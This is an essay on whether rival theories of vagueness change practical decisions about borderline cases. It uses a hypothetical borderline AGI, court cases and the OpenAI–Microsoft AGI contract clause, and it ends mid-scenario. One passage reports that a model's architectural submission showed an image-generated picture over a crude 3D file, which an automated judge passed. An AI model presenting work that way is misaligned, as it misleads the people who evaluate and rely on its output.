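# Whether the choice among theories of vagueness matters for disputes about AI risk

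## What a borderline case is, and four theories of it

Words such as "bald", "heap", "tall" and "old" have clear cases, clear non-cases and cases in between where competent speakers hesitate. Philosophers call such words vague and the in-between cases borderline cases. The subject goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC who is usually credited with the paradox of the heap. But philosophers worked out the main rival theories of borderline cases only in the past fifty years or so.

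Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence also use vague words. People ask whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), or whether an accident was a catastrophe, and they write these words into contracts, laws, bets and forecasts. If the rival theories of vagueness gave different advice about borderline cases, a question in the philosophy of language could affect a good deal of money and policy, but some philosophers think the theories all give the same advice.

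### A system that is neither clearly an AGI nor clearly not one

Imagine that a system, System B, attempts 240 real remote freelance projects, such as floor plans, advertisements, data analysis and web apps, and completes 168 of them to a standard that a paying client would accept. It writes better software than most programmers but cannot transcribe music. It works alone for days and then needs someone to sort out a muddle. Suppose a dozen well-informed people see every test result, spend as much time with the system as they like, and agree on every fact about what it does. When asked whether it is an AGI, some say "sort of", and others say yes and then take it back. System B is a borderline case of "AGI" because the term neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply, and no further inquiry would settle the matter.

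The 240 projects are real. They make up the Remote Labor Index, which according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page covers 23 freelance domains. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the non-profit that helped to build the index reported that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects at the index's release and that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, which comes to 38 projects. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave 16.1% for July 2026; the gap is smaller than one project.)

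So no system near System B's score had appeared on this measure. Ethan Mollick uses a looser standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. A higher score does not necessarily make it easier to judge whether a system is AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that beats humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contain.

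### Ambiguity, missing facts and generality

Many disputes about AGI are disputes over its definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied the word to $100 billion in profits. A system can meet one of these and fail the other. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The performance-based family supported the claim, three families did not, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence that the systems replace labour. Nobody else has repeated this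 author's scoring, but the general point about definitions hardly depends on it.

The term "AGI" is ambiguous because it has several meanings. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted, so a sceptic cannot tell what claim to dispute.

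A speaker can resolve ambiguity, but not vagueness, by saying which meaning she had in mind, a contrast drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. Suppose everybody in the room adopts OpenAI's definition of AGI. They would still hesitate over whether System B is "highly autonomous" if it needs help every few days, or whether it "outperforms" a professional if it is faster on some projects but sloppier. Someone who then announces that "highly autonomous" means "thirty days without human help" has replaced the term with a more exact one. That may be sensible, but she has not found out what the old term meant.

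People may also be unable to say whether a word applies because they lack facts. The encyclopedia's example is a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother cannot tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive she tries something else. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this a relative borderline case, because it is unclear only relative to one means of finding out. The Remote Labor Index contains another example. An automated judge passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed it on 6.25%. One of the model's architectural pictures looked excellent, but somebody settled whether the work was good by opening the 3D file beneath it, which contained a crude, untextured shape. An image generator had made the picture. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method could settle, and System B is meant to be such a case.

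A description can be broad without being vague. "Completes at least one of the 240 projects" applies to a system that completes one project and to a system that completes all 240, yet every system either meets it or does not. "Thirty-something" covers ten ages and has exact limits, unlike "thirty-ish." A forecaster who complains that a question is "too vague" often means that it is too general.

### The sorites paradox

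The paradox of the heap, or sorites (from the Greek for "heap"), turns borderline cases into a logical problem. Suppose for the sake of argument that only the number of completed projects decides whether a system is an AGI. Then:

1. A system that completes 0 of the 240 projects is not an AGI.
2. If a system that completes 0 projects is not an AGI, then neither is one that completes 1.
3. If a system that completes 1 project is not an AGI, then neither is one that completes 2.
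4. And so on, one project at a time, up to 240.

Therefore a system that completes all 240 is not an AGI.

Each step adds four tenths of a percentage point. Few people would say that completing one more ring design turns a system that is not an AGI into one that is. But if no single step makes that difference, a system that completes none of the 240 projects is not an AGI, and neither is one that completes them all, which seems false. Accepting this conclusion doesn't solve the problem, because the argument works equally well in reverse. If a system that completes all 240 is an AGI, and taking away one project never changes that, then a system that completes none is also an AGI.

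Someone might object that full marks on a freelance index are not enough for AGI. The argument still works if we add whatever else the word requires and arrange those improvements in equally small steps. Someone might also object that "most work" just means more than half, so the line falls at 121 projects. That would be right if the definition mentioned these 240 projects, but it mentions "economically valuable work", which is not limited to them.

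In classical logic, if a system completing 0 projects is not an AGI and one completing 240 is, then there is some number *n* such that a system completing *n* projects is not an AGI and one completing *n* + 1 is. Every theory of vagueness has to accept this conclusion, explain it away or change the logic. To compare four theories, suppose everyone agrees that 100 projects or fewer is clearly too few and 200 or more is clearly enough.

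### Supervaluationism

Kit Fine set out this theory for vague language in 1975, and Rosanna Keefe defended it in a book in 2000. On this theory, speakers have never decided exactly where "AGI" begins. We can make the word precise in many ways that respect its clear cases, and each way is an admissible precisification. In the example, these set the minimum for an AGI at 101 projects, 102, and so on up to 200. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "System B is an AGI" is true if the minimum is 168 or below and false if it is higher, so it has no truth value (a truth-value gap). "System B is an AGI or it is not" is true, because it is true on every precisification.

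On every precisification, some step of the sorites fails, so the general claim "one project never makes the difference" is false. But the step that fails differs from one precisification to another, so no particular step is false. The steps from 100 to 199 are neither true nor false.

Supervaluationism has consequences that many find hard to accept. Supervaluationists must say that there is a last number of projects that falls short of AGI, but that it is not true of any particular number that it is the last. They must also accept that an "either … or" statement can be true when neither half is. Keefe argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry, that these oddities are worth accepting because the theory does better overall than its rivals. Fine himself has since changed his view. In a 2020 book he gives up the idea that a single case can be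 borderline and treats borderline status as something that only a range of cases can have.

The ends of the borderline range are also unclear. For example, it may be hard to say whether a system that completes 97 projects is clearly not an AGI or already borderline. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for any theory that puts a sharply bounded zone between the yeses and the noes.

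### Epistemicism

Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen hold that there is an exact number of projects at which a system becomes an AGI, a claim other theorists try to avoid. The number might be 143 or 171, but on their view nobody can ever know which. "System B is an AGI" is therefore either true or false. They keep classical logic and hold that one step of the sorites is false.

Williamson explains the ignorance through margins for error. Someone knows that a system completing *n* projects is an AGI only if a system completing *n* − 1 would be one too; otherwise her belief is true only by luck. If 143 projects is the minimum for an AGI, nobody can know that 143 is enough, since 142 is not. He holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody can know all of that use or exactly how it determines the boundary.

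Opponents find this incredible, and even its defenders grant that it is counterintuitive. If people's use of "AGI" is evenly balanced over System B, it is unclear what makes the word apply or not apply. Williamson has suggested that a sentence is false by default if nothing makes it true, but others dispute this. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, offers a milder version that has no sharp line, though borderline cases still have hidden answers. On this version, the true applications of a vague word are scattered across the borderline range, so that 150 might qualify, 151 might not and 152 might again. This pattern is arguably stranger than a single cut-off.

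### Degree theories

Kenton Machina, Dorothy Edgington and Nicholas Smith hold, in different ways, that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. If "this system is an AGI" has degree 0 at 100 projects and rises by 0.01 with each further project until it reaches 1 at 200, it is true of System B to degree 0.68. In the best-known version, which uses rules due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of degree 1 only by the amount its second half is less true than its first. Each sorites step between 100 and 200 is therefore true to degree 0.99, which explains why each one looks fine. But a hundred losses of 0.01 add up to 1, the full difference between true and false.

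Degree theorists disagree about whether the sorites is valid. Machina counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is never less true than its least true premise. By that standard the sorites is invalid, because every premise is true to at least degree 0.99 and the conclusion is true to degree 0. Edgington rejects rules that compute the truth of a compound from the truth of its parts. She keeps classical logic and treats the argument as valid, with premises that are slightly less than fully true.

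Under the Łukasiewicz rules, "or" takes the higher of two degrees and "and" takes the lower. "System B is an AGI or it is not" is then only 0.68 true, and "System B both is and is not an AGI" is 0.32 true, though most people would call it false. Critics also ask what makes a degree 0.68 rather than 0.67. Degrees also rank all cases on a single scale, but a system that excels at code and fails at design may be neither more nor less of an AGI than one with the opposite profile. Williamson and Keefe make this objection using shades of red that differ in hue and brightness. The objection is stronger for AI because its abilities are so uneven.

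### Contextualism

On the fourth theory, the boundary of a vague word shifts with context. Hans Kamp proposed the first version in 1981, and Delia Graff Fara, Diana Raffman and Stewart Shapiro developed others. For Fara, what counts as tall, or as an AGI, depends on which differences matter to the speaker at the time. An economist estimating job losses might therefore correctly call System B an AGI, while an engineer deciding whether to leave it unattended might correctly deny that it is one. Shapiro gives speakers even more freedom, since in a borderline case a competent speaker's judgement makes the description correct as long as her audience accepts it.

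Contextualists argue that the sorites is persuasive because looking at two neighbouring systems together makes their similarity stand out, and it is then true that both count or neither does, so the boundary never falls between the two being compared. Raffman also predicted that a person who goes step by step along a series and switches to the other word will, if she turns back, apply the new word to some items she had just described with the old one. Raffman later confirmed this in an experiment with two psychologists.

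But Watson expects that even with the context fixed, an ideal jury of competent speakers with a single purpose would fail to agree on a last case. Jason Stanley makes a related point about grammar. In "if that one is an AGI then that one is too, and then that one is too", the word "AGI" occurs only once, so its meaning seems unable to shift along the way. Contextualists therefore often add another theory to handle the cases that remain unclear within one context. On Fara's view, the boundary at any moment is sharp but unknowable, so some classify her as an epistemicist. Shapiro uses a variant of supervaluationism. Raffman has since moved to a theory on which vague words have many equally permissible stopping places even within one context, and she does not regard it as contextualist.

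| Theory | "System B is an AGI" | "System B is an AGI or it is not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True |
| Epistemicism | True or false; nobody can know which | True |
| Degree theory | True to an intermediate degree, here 0.68 | 0.68 true under the Łukasiewicz rules; fully true for Edgington |
| Contextualism | True in some contexts, false in others; may be unclear within one | Depends on the theory joined to it |

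### The convergence view, and a way to test it

Stephen Schiffer, a philosopher at New York University, remarks that none of these theories is close to general acceptance. This would be a problem for anyone who had to act on a borderline case if practical advice depended on choosing among them. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, argues that it does not, at least in law, because a judge must rule one way or the other and cannot discover the answer whichever theory is right. The convergence view extends this claim beyond law and holds that the theories recommend the same conduct. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt replied that a judge's theory may still affect how she conceives of her decision, and through that how she reaches it.

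To check the view against cases one has to keep the theory apart from the practical norm, the rule that turns a theory into advice. The test is to hold every practical norm fixed, change only the theory, and see which of these results:

- (a) the recommended act changes;
- (b) only the description of the act changes, for instance from finding a fact to making a decision;
- (c) nothing changes.

Suppose an editor must file an encyclopedia entry on System B under "AGI" or under "other systems". If her rule is to file entries by release date, the choice of theory makes no difference, which is result (c). If her rule is "file it correctly if you can tell what is correct, and otherwise where most readers will look", we get result (b). An epistemicist and a supervaluationist choose the same heading, but the epistemicist thinks the editor may have got it wrong, while the supervaluationist thinks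 there was no fact for her to get wrong.

Now suppose the rule is "put under AGI only what is truly an AGI, and everything else under the other heading". The supervaluationist files System B under "other systems", since it is not true that it is an AGI. The epistemicist cannot tell what the rule requires of her, and the degree theorist needs to know what degree of truth counts as "truly". This looks like (a), but the disagreement depends partly on the word "truly", and the convergence theorist can ask why an epistemicist would adopt a rule that she knows she cannot follow. If she replaces it with "only what we know to be an AGI", she files System B under "other systems" too.

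## A judge with a borderline case: the argument that the theory makes no difference

Unlike the editor who had to file System B, a judge usually cannot change a rule that proves hard to follow, because somebody else wrote the law. Two parties are waiting, and she has to rule for one of them. The strongest case for the convergence view comes from philosophers who asked whether a theory of vagueness would help her.

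Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used the example of a council tax on any property that counts as a "dwelling". Suppose a woman owns a boathouse with a bed and a stove but no running water, and sleeps there about ninety nights a year. She doesn't pay the tax, and the council takes her to court. The judge visits the boathouse and reads the statute, the earlier decisions and the commentaries. The judge now knows everything relevant, and the boathouse is still neither clearly a dwelling nor clearly not one.

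### Schiffer's argument

In *A Little Help from Your Friends?*, Schiffer (2001) recalls accepting an invitation to a symposium on vagueness and law because he hoped to apply his own theory of vague language to the problems of the courts. After "a bit of homework" he decided that legal theorists would gain nothing from theories of vagueness, even a correct one.

For a supervaluationist, "the boathouse is a dwelling" is neither true nor false. For an epistemicist it is one or the other, but nobody can find out which. A degree theorist might call it true to degree 0.6. The judge still has to rule, and she cannot base her ruling on whether the boathouse is a dwelling if there is no fact about that, or if there is one that nobody can know. So Schiffer argues that it should make no difference to her which is the case. Nor would it help her to learn that Łukasiewicz's rules are the right logic for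 vague words.

She does need to know what a judge may consider when the legal materials do not settle the case, such as the purpose of the tax or the effect of her ruling on later cases. That is a question about what judges ought to do, and Schiffer thinks no theory of vagueness answers it.

Schiffer's claim is only about the theories that philosophers built to solve the sorites paradox. He does not deny that philosophers can help lawyers with vagueness, and he mentions Timothy Endicott's book *Vagueness in Law* as an important contribution. He also thinks that a legal theorist needs a few "platitudes" that nearly all the sorites theorists accept. These are that almost every word is vague, that we could not replace our words with perfectly precise ones, that a vague sentence can still be clearly true or clearly false, and that nobody can know on which side a borderline case falls.

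The argument depends heavily on that final platitude, which puts the epistemicist judge in the same position as all the others. According to Asgeirsson (2022), in *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion*, David Barnett and Cian Dorr dispute it, arguing that when a case is borderline, it can be indeterminate whether a fully informed person knows the answer. Theirs is a minority view, but it makes a difference to a judge, as we will see.

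### Greenawalt's two judges

Greenawalt (2001), in *Vagueness and Judicial Responses to Legal Indeterminacy*, answered Schiffer in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that theories of vagueness have no direct implications for how judges should decide borderline cases, but he thought a judge's theory could change how she works. He described two judges to illustrate this, and Schiffer later quoted those passages at length.

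Judges X and Y both know that many kinds of legal material may bear on a question, that the answer may remain indeterminate after they have read all of it, and that they must rule anyway. Judge X, whose view is roughly supervaluationist, rejects bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. She thinks that a legal question without a determinate answer has no true answer. Judge Y, an epistemicist, accepts bivalence and thinks that such a question has a true answer that nobody can discover.

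Greenawalt expected X to assume, when faced with a very difficult question, that the law has no answer to it. She would then turn to non-legal considerations, such as which result is desirable and which rule would be sound for future cases. He expected Y to keep studying the law. Someone deciding whether a man is bald has nothing more to investigate after looking at his head, but a judge has "inexhaustible legal materials", and studying them further may bring her closer to what the law requires.

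Schiffer replied that this cannot be right once both judges have concluded that the case is borderline. Y believes that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case, so it would be "utterly irrational" of her to keep looking for it. She still has to rule, so she will turn to the same non-legal considerations as X.

But Greenawalt seems to have had an earlier moment in mind, when the judge does not yet know whether the case is borderline or only hard. Schiffer finds no reason why X and Y should behave differently at that moment. The example stipulates that both judges have the same grasp of what bears on the answer. X has no reason to expect more indeterminate questions than Y does, because they disagree about what indeterminacy is, not about how often it occurs. X also has no reason to give up sooner, because she wants the determinate answer, if there is one, as much as Y does.

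Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after a month of reading each judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the old cases settle the matter and a 70 percent chance that the boathouse is borderline. Another week of reading has a one in five chance of finding the answer if the old cases settle it, and no chance if the boathouse is borderline. Each judge therefore has a 6 percent chance (0.3 × 0.2) of finding the answer in another week, and the delay is the same for both. Schiffer seems to be right that X and Y should stop at the same time.

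The calculation assumes, however, that reading is useless in a borderline case. The platitude rules out only knowledge, and someone who cannot know an answer can sometimes still improve her guess. Nobody can know exactly how many people were in Rome on the day Caesar died, but a historian who reads more can make a better estimate. If Y thinks that further reading can make one answer more probable even in a borderline case, she has a reason to go on that X lacks, since X thinks there is no answer to estimate. An epistemicist can consistently think that reading helps in this way. Williamson's margins for error explain why nobody can know where a boundary lies, but they do not obviously make every guess equally good.

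This matters more if judges can never be sure that a case is borderline. Asgeirsson reports that a growing number of philosophers, including Raffman, doubt that there are any clear borderline cases. If they are right, judges with difficult cases usually face the uncertainty that Greenawalt described.

### Weber's Irrelevance Thesis

Weber (2019), in *The Relevance of Philosophical Theories of Vagueness to Legal Interpretation*, gives the most systematic version of Schiffer's claim. His "Irrelevance Thesis" is that which theory of vagueness we should prefer is irrelevant to legal interpretation, though he grants that lawyers need to understand vagueness itself.

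He tests the thesis on an example of Endicott's. A law forbids anyone to play music in public at a volume that causes serious distress to local residents. A million people each organise a rave, with the same music and under the same conditions. The first rave is extremely loud, each later one is imperceptibly quieter than the one before, and the last is barely audible. If the police charge all the organisers, the judge should obviously convict the first and acquit the last. So at some point she must convict one organiser and acquit the next, although nobody could hear the difference between their raves. That violates the principle that courts should treat like cases alike.

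A rule for unclear cases, for instance that the prosecution loses whenever it is indeterminate whether the law applies, doesn't remove the problem. The judge would still need to know where the unclear cases begin, and they have no sharp boundary.

Weber then considers what the judge would do if each theory were true. If epistemicism is true, there is a right place to draw the line, but the judge cannot find it, so she draws the line where it seems most appropriate. If supervaluationism is true, then for some organisers it is neither true nor false that they broke the law. The court has no third verdict, so the judge must convict or acquit them, and again she does what seems most appropriate. If a degree theory is true, an organiser may have broken the law to degree 0.4, but the judge cannot convict him to degree 0.4.

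Weber concedes that if the boundary of "serious distress" moves with the context, as contextualists hold, the judge can cite a change of context to justify convicting one organiser and acquitting his neighbour. But he adds that contextualism still does not tell her where to draw the line, and that similar cases still get different verdicts.

The concession has some value, because judges have to give reasons. But the convicted organiser can reasonably reply that nothing changed between his rave and the next except the judge's attention. A judge who heard the cases in the opposite order might have acquitted him, much as Raffman's subjects changed their descriptions when they went back along a series. Contextualism may explain why each ruling seemed right to the judge when she made it, but it hardly shows that she treated the two men fairly.

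Weber also denies that an epistemicist judge could rely on probabilities instead. He is responding to the philosopher Scott Soames, who thinks that if epistemicism were true, lawmakers could not use vague words to delegate decisions to courts. Suppose we somehow knew that exactly 1,000 of the raves were borderline. We could not infer that the 100 loudest were probably illegal unless the boundary was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, and Weber sees no reason to believe that. For all we know, it is much more likely to fall among the ten loudest.

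He is right that equal chances need an argument. But on any view about where the boundary probably lies, a louder rave is at least as likely to be illegal as a quieter one, so an epistemicist judge can start by ranking raves by how likely they are to be illegal. If her rule were "give the answer that is more likely to be true", she would have to judge roughly whether a given rave is more than 50 percent likely to be illegal. Judge X could not apply that rule, because she thinks that neither answer is true. The two judges would then proceed differently, though courts ordinarily use the balance of probabilities to settle what happened, not what a word means.

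The step from "neither true nor false" to "convict or acquit" also depends on courts having only two verdicts. Weber calls this legal bivalence and notes that the legal scholar Adam Kolber has argued for softening it. If the fine for loud music rose smoothly from nothing at the quiet end of the series to the full amount at the loud end, neighbouring organisers would pay almost the same, and the problem of like cases would largely disappear. A degree theorist would find this natural, since the fine could follow the degree to which each organiser broke the law. An epistemicist could support the same scale simply because she thinks it unfair to fine one man heavily and another nothing over a tiny difference in volume. Many arrangements outside the courts already work with quantities, such as the price of a bet.

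Schiffer still thinks it irrelevant which theory of vagueness is correct, but he later came to hold that two features of vague words matter to judges. First, the range of borderline cases shifts somewhat from one use of a word to another. If a lawyer's firm is at Park Avenue and 60th Street, "he works in Midtown" would very likely count as true, but "she lives in Midtown", said of a woman with an apartment at the same address, is more likely to count as false or borderline. Second, speakers don't know exactly what the range is on a given occasion, or what determines it. Schiffer uses this against textualism, the doctrine that a law means only what its text meant when the lawmakers wrote it, because judges often cannot recover that meaning precisely enough to decide a case. Weber answers that judges would have this problem whether or not they accepted Schiffer's explanation of it. A textualist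 can recognize without a theory of meaning that a text has no clear meaning she can find, and she must then look for other grounds for her decision.

### Why describing is not enough

Weber's general reason for the Irrelevance Thesis is that theories of vagueness are descriptive. They explain how people use vague words, not how anyone should act, while what a court should do about a borderline case is a normative question.

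Theories of vagueness could affect conduct even if they don't recommend any way of acting. Toxicology doesn't recommend any either, but a cook who doesn't want to poison her guests will serve different mushrooms depending on which toxicologist she believes, because she combines a description with a norm she already accepts. To rule out a similar effect for theories of vagueness, a convergence theorist needs Schiffer's reason, which is that nobody can observe or find out the things on which the theories differ. The cook, by contrast, can learn which mushroom is which.

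Legal writers disagree about whether the choice of theory matters. The philosopher of law Andrei Marmor remarks in passing that in law it mostly makes no difference which theory one works with. Silk, who quotes this remark in a footnote, observes in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that most writers have thought the opposite. Endicott, for example, holds that if epistemicism is right, there is always a right answer to whether a vague law applies.

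Silk disagrees with Endicott, and he also defends epistemicism against Soames's argument about delegation. He shows that an epistemicist can consistently accept a legal principle that lets the judge rule either way in a borderline case. He also describes a contextualist who accepts stricter norms, under which judges must presuppose that the law's words have the same exact meaning as when the lawmakers used them, and may not decide borderline cases on independent moral grounds. So a theory of vagueness alone doesn't determine how much freedom a judge has.

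Silk shows that each theory can go with different advice if we choose suitable norms. This doesn't settle whether the convergence view is true, because he changes the norm along with the theory. The convergence view requires the advice to stay the same when only the theory changes. Someone who already accepts a norm, or has signed a contract that contains one, can't always pick a new one to suit her theory.

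Hunt (2016), in *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation*, argues that a judge who accepts epistemicism about the law must treat every vague legal statement as true or false and must explain the vagueness as ignorance. On his account, Michael Moore's theory of legal interpretation fails the second requirement, and Ronald Dworkin's fits epistemicism only if we extend the ignorance to moral and other evaluative questions. Even if Hunt is right, this only limits which legal theories a judge can consistently combine with epistemicism. It would change her ruling on the boathouse only if she had to give up a legal theory that would have led her to a different ruling.

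### When a norm makes the theory matter

Asgeirsson provides a more direct test. He starts from norms that he thinks lawyers and philosophers should find hard to reject, and the first of them comes from Raz:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to act only if she could know it.
2. Someone violates a legal rule only if she acts against a reason which that rule gives her.
3. A court must find for a defendant who clearly violated no rule.

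The argument also uses Schiffer's platitude that nobody can know whether a borderline building is a dwelling. It follows that "the boathouse is a dwelling" cannot be a reason for its owner to pay the tax. She violates no rule by not paying, and the court must find for her. But almost every legal theorist thinks that a court may decide such a case either way, as long as no other legal rule settles it. Dworkin is the only exception Asgeirsson knows of.

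One way to resolve the inconsistency is to give up the platitude. On Barnett and Dorr's view, it is indeterminate whether the owner could have known that the boathouse is a dwelling. It is then also indeterminate whether she violated the rule, so the court again has discretion. Asgeirsson's three norms stay the same, but the judge must rule for the owner on the usual account of borderline cases and may rule against the owner on the minority account. This is result (a), a change in the recommended act.

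This does not yet distinguish supervaluationism, epistemicism, degree theories and contextualism, since in their standard versions nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. Whether they differ depends on how we read "could know" in norm 1. If it means that a human being could find out under ideal conditions, all four lead to a ruling for the owner. If it means only that an omniscient being would know, epistemicism and supervaluationism lead to different results. An omniscient being would know where the epistemicist's hidden boundary lies, but on supervaluationism there is no hidden boundary to know. So the supervaluationist judge must find for the owner, while the epistemicist judge cannot tell whether the owner had a reason to pay.

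It is hard to see why anyone would want that weaker norm. Telling the owner that an omniscient being would have known to pay is no help. The convergence theorist can therefore say that sensible norms depend on what people can find out, and that such norms lead to the same ruling on all the standard theories. For example, Hunt describes Joel Feinberg's proposal about the duty to rescue strangers, which would hold people liable only when it was clearly reasonable to expect them to help, and would let off everybody in the uncertain middle. A judge can follow this rule without deciding why the middle is uncertain, although she will still have trouble saying where it begins.

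Some accepted norms do mention truth, however, and people may not be able to avoid them. Judges, for example, are supposed to mean what they say. *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007), a critical discussion of Sorensen's view, reports that he equates rulings on borderline cases with lies, partly because he thinks borderline sentences have truth-values. If he is right, a judge who writes "this boathouse is a dwelling" asserts something she cannot know. On Shapiro's contextualism, her statement is correct as long as her audience accepts it, so she need not be lying. An honest judge who accepts epistemicism might instead write "the court will treat the boathouse as a dwelling", which would change the wording of the judgment but not the owner's tax.

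Judges also have an unusual number of other reasons to turn to. Asgeirsson compares two promises. A father promises to take his family to the park on Sunday if it isn't raining, and on Sunday there is a drizzle that is borderline rain. He can consider what the family would enjoy, and he should presumably take them. A woman promises a stranger ten dollars if the next man she sees is bald, and the next man is borderline bald. It isn't clear that she has anything else to go on. A judge is much more like the father, so a judge's ability to manage without a theory of vagueness is weak evidence that people who have only the words of a promise can do the same.

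Disputes about AI involve several kinds of norms. Many bets and contracts follow the norm "pay only if the terms are true". If the terms require an AGI and the system is System B, a supervaluationist will say that no payment is due, while an epistemicist will say that payment may be due but nobody can tell. "Score a forecast by whether the event happened" assumes that the event either did or didn't happen. A legislator might prefer "punish a developer only for a breach that it could have recognised", which depends on knowledge and so seems a much smaller problem for the convergence view. Policy analysts often follow the norm "weigh each outcome by its probability", which requires a credence in "this outcome is a catastrophe" even when the outcome is borderline, and philosophers of vagueness disagree about what that credence should be.

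## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft applied the norm "pay only if the terms are true" to the word "AGI". From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft would have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had built an AGI. During that time, the companies changed who would decide whether OpenAI had built one and which rights Microsoft would lose.

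### How the clause changed

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. He described an AGI as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, an AGI need only be a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If System B is not a world expert in anything, it comes much closer to the charter's definition than to Brockman's.

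By November 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI had stated on its website that the six members of its non-profit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI". An AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", though Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier systems. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual to leave something so specific to a board, but he saw no legal obstacle. He also thought the relationship with Microsoft could lead to a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its non-profit mission.

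An undisclosed agreement from the same year reportedly contained a different test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024, and Willison (2026) quotes a summary of its report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

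The test's $100 billion threshold is exact, but "the ability to generate" that sum is vague. Suppose System B could earn $100 billion if OpenAI ran it for fifteen years and hired thousands of people to fix its mistakes. It would be unclear whether System B or the staff had the ability to generate the money. Still, most disputes under this test would probably have been about unknown facts, such as future sales, which time would have settled. The test also has little to do with what most people mean by AGI, since a very profitable chatbot could pass it.

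Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. On 28 October OpenAI (2025) announced new terms, under which an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. (Two months earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder pointed out.) OpenAI used several expressions for the moment at which the companies' rights would change:

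| Right or duty | Lasts until |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft's exclusive IP rights, and the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to developers | "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" |
| Limits on the computing power of models, if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | AGI "being declared" |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | The panel "verifies AGI", or the end of 2030 if that comes first |
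| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | The panel "verifies AGI" |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models built after AGI | The end of 2032 |

So Microsoft would no longer lose access to the models themselves when AGI arrived. OpenAI's *Our structure* page also no longer includes the sentence about the board's power to determine when AGI has been reached.

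In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners and issued a joint statement with Microsoft the same day. According to OpenAI (2026), the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. The companies did not publish the definition.

Two months later the clause was gone. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The percentage is 20, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The announcement does not mention AGI, but both the news report and Willison read the phrase about progress as the end of the AGI clause. The companies replaced the vague word with dates and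 a cap. They kept at least one vague condition, since OpenAI's products will still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities".

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

A court might have had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI while the clause was still in force. In his 2024 complaint against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that it was, and that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it. He withdrew that suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court two months later. The federal case went to trial in 2026 on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the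 breach. Musk said he would appeal, PBS reported.

The trial therefore left open whether GPT-4 was an AGI. GPT-4 would have been a poor test case for theories of vagueness anyway, because it was fairly clearly not an AGI under the charter's definition.

### A panel verifies System B

System B is a better test. Suppose that the October 2025 terms had stayed in force and the contract defined AGI in the charter's words. As before, only the number of completed freelance projects counts, 100 out of 240 is clearly too few, and 200 is clearly enough. OpenAI's best system completes 118 projects in January and five more each month, so the November version, System B, completes 168. In November OpenAI declares System B to be an AGI. The panel's experts agree on every fact about it, and they verify the declaration the following January.

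An epistemicist thinks the panel was looking for a fact. If the true minimum is 143, the panel was right by luck, and if it is 171, the panel was wrong and nobody can ever show it.

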